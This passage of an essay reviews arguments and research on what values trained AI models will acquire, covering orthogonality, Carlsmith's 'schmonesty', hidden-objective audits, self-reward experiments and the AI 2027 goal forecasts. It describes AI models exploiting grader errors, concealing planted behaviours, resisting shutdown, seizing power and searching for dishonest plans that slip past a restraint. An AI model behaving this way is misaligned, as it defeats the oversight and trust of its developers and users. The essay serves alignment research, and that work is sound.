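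Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same argument to values that sound more appealing. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that loved simplicity would love humans, because humans are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI has hoped, for similar reasons, that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would treat people well. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest choosing any concrete measure of truth and asking what would score highest on it. An AI that wanted true statements could print arithmetic forever. Even if it preferred the kinds of truths people tend to express, keeping people happy and free wouldn't be the most efficient way to produce them.

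*Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement, addresses the objection that a superintelligence could easily be generous. It presents a dialogue between two intelligent birds whose species feels that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird argues that spacefaring aliens would surely get their nests right in the end, since doing so would take them almost no effort. The other answers that correct nests wouldn't be among the aliens' priorities at all.

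The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. If one mind can work out how to make titanium cubes for money, another could do the same calculations and act on them without wanting money. We therefore can't count on a clever enough AI to notice that cubes are pointless and stop. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the thesis doesn't establish how easy any such mind is to create, so it can't by itself support a forecast of what advanced AI will value.

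Some invented numbers show what the birds are disagreeing about. Suppose an AI gives a share x of its resources to people's welfare and the rest to symmetrical objects, and that welfare has weight a in its score. If each extra unit of resources counts as much as the last, then

score = a × x + (1 − a) × (1 − x).

With a = 0.01, the AI gives people nothing, because every unit adds more to the score as symmetry. If returns diminish, as in

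score = a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x),

the best share is x = a. People then get 1 percent, which in a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be a billion stars. If the weight is zero, they get nothing under either formula.

The forecast that people lose everything assumes either that none of the AI's values concerns people or that the AI trades its values off so that the strongest one gets everything. Someone who thinks the AI's values are unpredictable can defend this assumption only by arguing that few of the likely values concern people, which again raises the question of whether all possible values are equally likely. Even if the AI gave some weight to people's welfare, that would do them little good if its idea of welfare were distorted.

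### Bear fat and ice cream

The book uses food to illustrate how hard tastes are to predict. In its example, aliens who studied human evolution would expect people to want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but people fill their shops with ice cream instead. *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes trying the snack and finding it surprisingly good. Other people tried it too, and of the six who completed a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one called it a tie. The tasters were volunteers comparing a novelty, made with fancy salt and local honey, with their memory of ice cream. Still, the aliens' prediction seems roughly right.

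In the online discussion, one defender of the example replied that the aliens might know that people like fat, sugar and salt without knowing which foods containing them people would like best, and that the example was never about a particular snack. Another commenter suspected that ice cream also succeeded partly because of accidents of history and culture, which studying taste buds would not reveal.

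How precisely we need to predict an AI's values depends on what the forecast is for. An alien opening a food shop on Earth would need to know that humans like ice cream, but an alien who only wondered whether humans would drink jet fuel would not. Somebody might correctly guess that a trained AI will like finished tasks, high scores and economical use of resources, without knowing its favourite version of any of them. That rough guess would be enough to plan tests around. It would be much less useful if the AI could pursue its favourite version to the limit, since small differences in taste might then lead to very different worlds.

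Another critic asked why AIs should develop bizarre tastes when nearly all living things have very normal ones, such as the human liking for ice cream. Someone answered that ice cream seems normal only because humans eat it. The critic agreed that human tastes are slightly odd but said they aren't extreme, since people don't devote their lives to eating as much sugar as they can survive. An AI's tastes might likewise be odd but not extreme, unless there is some other reason for them to be extreme.

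The book does offer such a reason, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a huge mix of preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that the AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. If each preference had an independent 1 percent chance of being open-ended, an AI with 200 preferences would have an 87 percent chance of having at least one that was, while an AI with five would have a 5 percent chance. The argument therefore depends on the AI having a great many preferences, and Carlsmith finds no strong case for that in the book. An AI might, for example, want only some strange version of reward.

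### Alien drives that are good enough

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks it plausible that AI motives will be strange, and he grants that a world optimised very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be nearly worthless to people. But he argues that developers need AIs that follow instructions safely, not a system they could trust to optimise the future without correction. In his view, this safety depends mostly on whether the AI rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, and much less on what it would do with the universe.

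An AI could have a strange motive for rejecting dangerous actions and still reject them. Image classifiers don't recognise things quite as people do, and attackers can fool them with altered pictures that would fool no human. Yet they identify cats well enough in photographs unlike those they trained on. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Two people can likewise both be honest even though their ideas of honesty differ somewhat.

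He also suspects that small errors do less damage in a restraint than in a goal. An AI needs a less accurate concept of a cat to recognise cats in photographs than to produce the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the highest-scoring image can find images that score well only because the concept is wrong. A restraint can work more like a filter. The AI checks that a plan is honest enough, then uses other criteria to choose among the plans that pass.

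A determined planner can search for dishonest plans that the filter fails to reject. Suppose schmonesty allows one dishonest plan in 1,000. An AI that considers a single dishonest plan will almost certainly reject it, but one that considers 10,000 for an ambitious goal can expect about ten to pass. Carlsmith calls this "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the main difficulties. Even an AI with a perfectly human idea of honesty would be tempted to take over the world if it had enough honest ways to do so.

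His remedy is partly to give AIs few opportunities to take over. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so any open-ended want would be enough to make it try. If it had few opportunities, its scruples or its fear of failure might outweigh the want.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would meet them constantly, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could limit increases in an AI's capabilities to periods when it has no chance to go rogue, then test and train it at its new level before trusting it with anything important. The plan is sensible, but it works only if developers take the time and the AI doesn't see through the tests. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict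 how a restraint will apply in a new case. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, and wants to use earlier systems to find a way to avoid doing so.

He also complains that pessimists learn only from bad behaviour. If strange behaviour is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in new situations is evidence that it is easier. The AIs that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for recognisable ends, such as being helpful, finishing a task or surviving. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange goal. His point is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect serious failures only once an AI has options that present systems lack, so good behaviour now is weaker evidence against their view than he suggests.

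### Sixty runs of one small model

If chance largely decides a model's tastes, training the same model twice should give different results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small open chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times from the same starting point, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were questions about the model itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to name a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria, and used that number to train it. In 30 of the runs, Zhong told the model that it could use this chance to shape itself, while in the other 30 Zhong only asked for a grade.

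All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings much as a person would, while others expressed bliss, love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One wrote hyphenated word salad, and another praised its own draft as complete and well structured. The original model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained ones gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Each was largely consistent from one question to the next, so most seem to have settled into a character.

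Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. Many of the trained models also said yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious. The larger limitation for forecasting is that the reward had no fixed target. The model's inclinations at each moment set the reward, so an early accident could reinforce itself. In ordinary training, the standards used by tests and graders don't change to suit the model, so separate runs have less room to diverge. The result may be better evidence about a future system that revises its own values than about one that developers train in the usual way.

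Some other models turned out more predictable. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes using reinforcement learning to stop two models from identifying as AIs, without specifying what they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B became much the same Catholic American woman, though her name varied. Llama 3.1 8B became a different character each time, but always an outdoorsy, working-class American. Anyone who had seen a few runs could have predicted Mistral's next character fairly closely, and Llama's only in general terms. The reward favoured coherent identities that weren't AIs, so it is no surprise that the characters were human.

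### Finding a taste after training

Developers who can't predict a model's tastes might still find them once the model exists. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a test of this. The researchers gave a model the hidden aim of doing whatever the automatic graders used in training mistakenly favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. They taught it about many such mistakes through invented documents, then trained it to exploit some of them, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three discovered the aim, and the team that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

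*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used another model to write varied prompts for the model being tested. It had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations.

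That difference makes leftover tastes harder to find, because a taste that grew out of rewarded behaviour would have no document describing it. The auditors also had the advantage of knowing that somebody had planted something, and every planted behaviour was one a person had thought of and could name. A preference for a nonhuman symmetry might appear only as a slight bias across thousands of choices. Audits should be more useful for predicting the near future, since it is reasonable to guess that a taste found in one model will also appear in the next model trained on its outputs.

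### A list of possible goals

*What goals will AIs have?*, by several of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to forecast the goals of the scenario's fictional system Agent-3. Agent-3 is pretrained on text and then trained with vast amounts of reinforcement learning. The paper lists six hypotheses and two ways of mixing them. Three forecasters, Daniel, Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be a prominent part of the truth. Their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent because more than one hypothesis can be true.

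| What guides the system | Daniel | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or useful means that became ends | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different contexts | 80% | 90% | 80% |
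| Several goals weighed against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Preferences left over from training fall into the list's category of proxies. The list's example is an agent that plays thousands of video games early in its training and comes to like making scores go up. If someone later added a score counter to its office chat software, the agent would neglect some of its work to raise the number. A small real precedent is a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the corner.

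The same entry covers means that are useful for almost any goal, such as learning things or gathering resources, which an AI might come to value as ends. A taste for low memory use is a proxy tied to certain tasks, but it also resembles these means because saving a scarce resource helps with many other tasks. That makes general thrift easier to predict than a love of symmetry.

Reward-seeking has its own entry on the list, and the persona view comes under "something else", which includes characters and clichés learned from text. Habits fit less well because the list is about goals. The closest entry is a system with different goals in different contexts, which all three forecasters thought likely. One commenter suggested that the most important distinction might be whether an AI has goals about outcomes or has virtues, habits or rules, a distinction that cuts across the whole list. A slightly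 wrong goal about outcomes could be disastrous, while a slightly wrong virtue might leave the AI badly dysfunctional without leading directly to disaster. Carlsmith makes much the same argument with the example of schmonesty.

### What a forecaster should measure

Predicting which odd values a model might keep from training requires a record of every feature that went together with high scores, including those nobody meant to reward. Testers could then offer the model options with far more of one such feature than anything it met in training, but less of what the developers wanted. The more of the developers' goal the model gives up for that feature, the stronger its preference for the feature would appear to be. These tests can only cover features that someone has noticed, so passing them all would be weak evidence that no odd preferences remain.

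If the persona view is right, the most useful measurements are made on the base model, before it is trained into an assistant. They would show which characters the base model treats as plausible assistants, and how those characters behave when they have power or free time. Changing the mix of characters in the pretraining text should then change the finished model's preferences in a predictable direction.

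A forecaster who expects reward-seeking should watch what models believe about graders, and repeat Højmark and colleagues' test as training becomes longer and more varied. The effect grew during o3's training, but vigji did not find it in Olmo 3, so the forecaster should find out how much reinforcement learning it takes to produce the effect, and how varied that training must be. Beyond that point, the forecaster would learn more about a model's behaviour by studying the graders than by asking the model what it likes. The forecaster would also need to test what the model does when it believes no grader exists.

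Someone who expects training to leave only habits, rather than final values, could predict a model's behavior by measuring how often each habit appears in each kind of context and how quickly that rate changes. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could help explain the changes. The forecast for a new situation would start from the most similar situations in training and assume the model has no goal. It would be badly wrong if a model in an unfamiliar situation kept finding new ways to reach the same odd result when its usual method was blocked.
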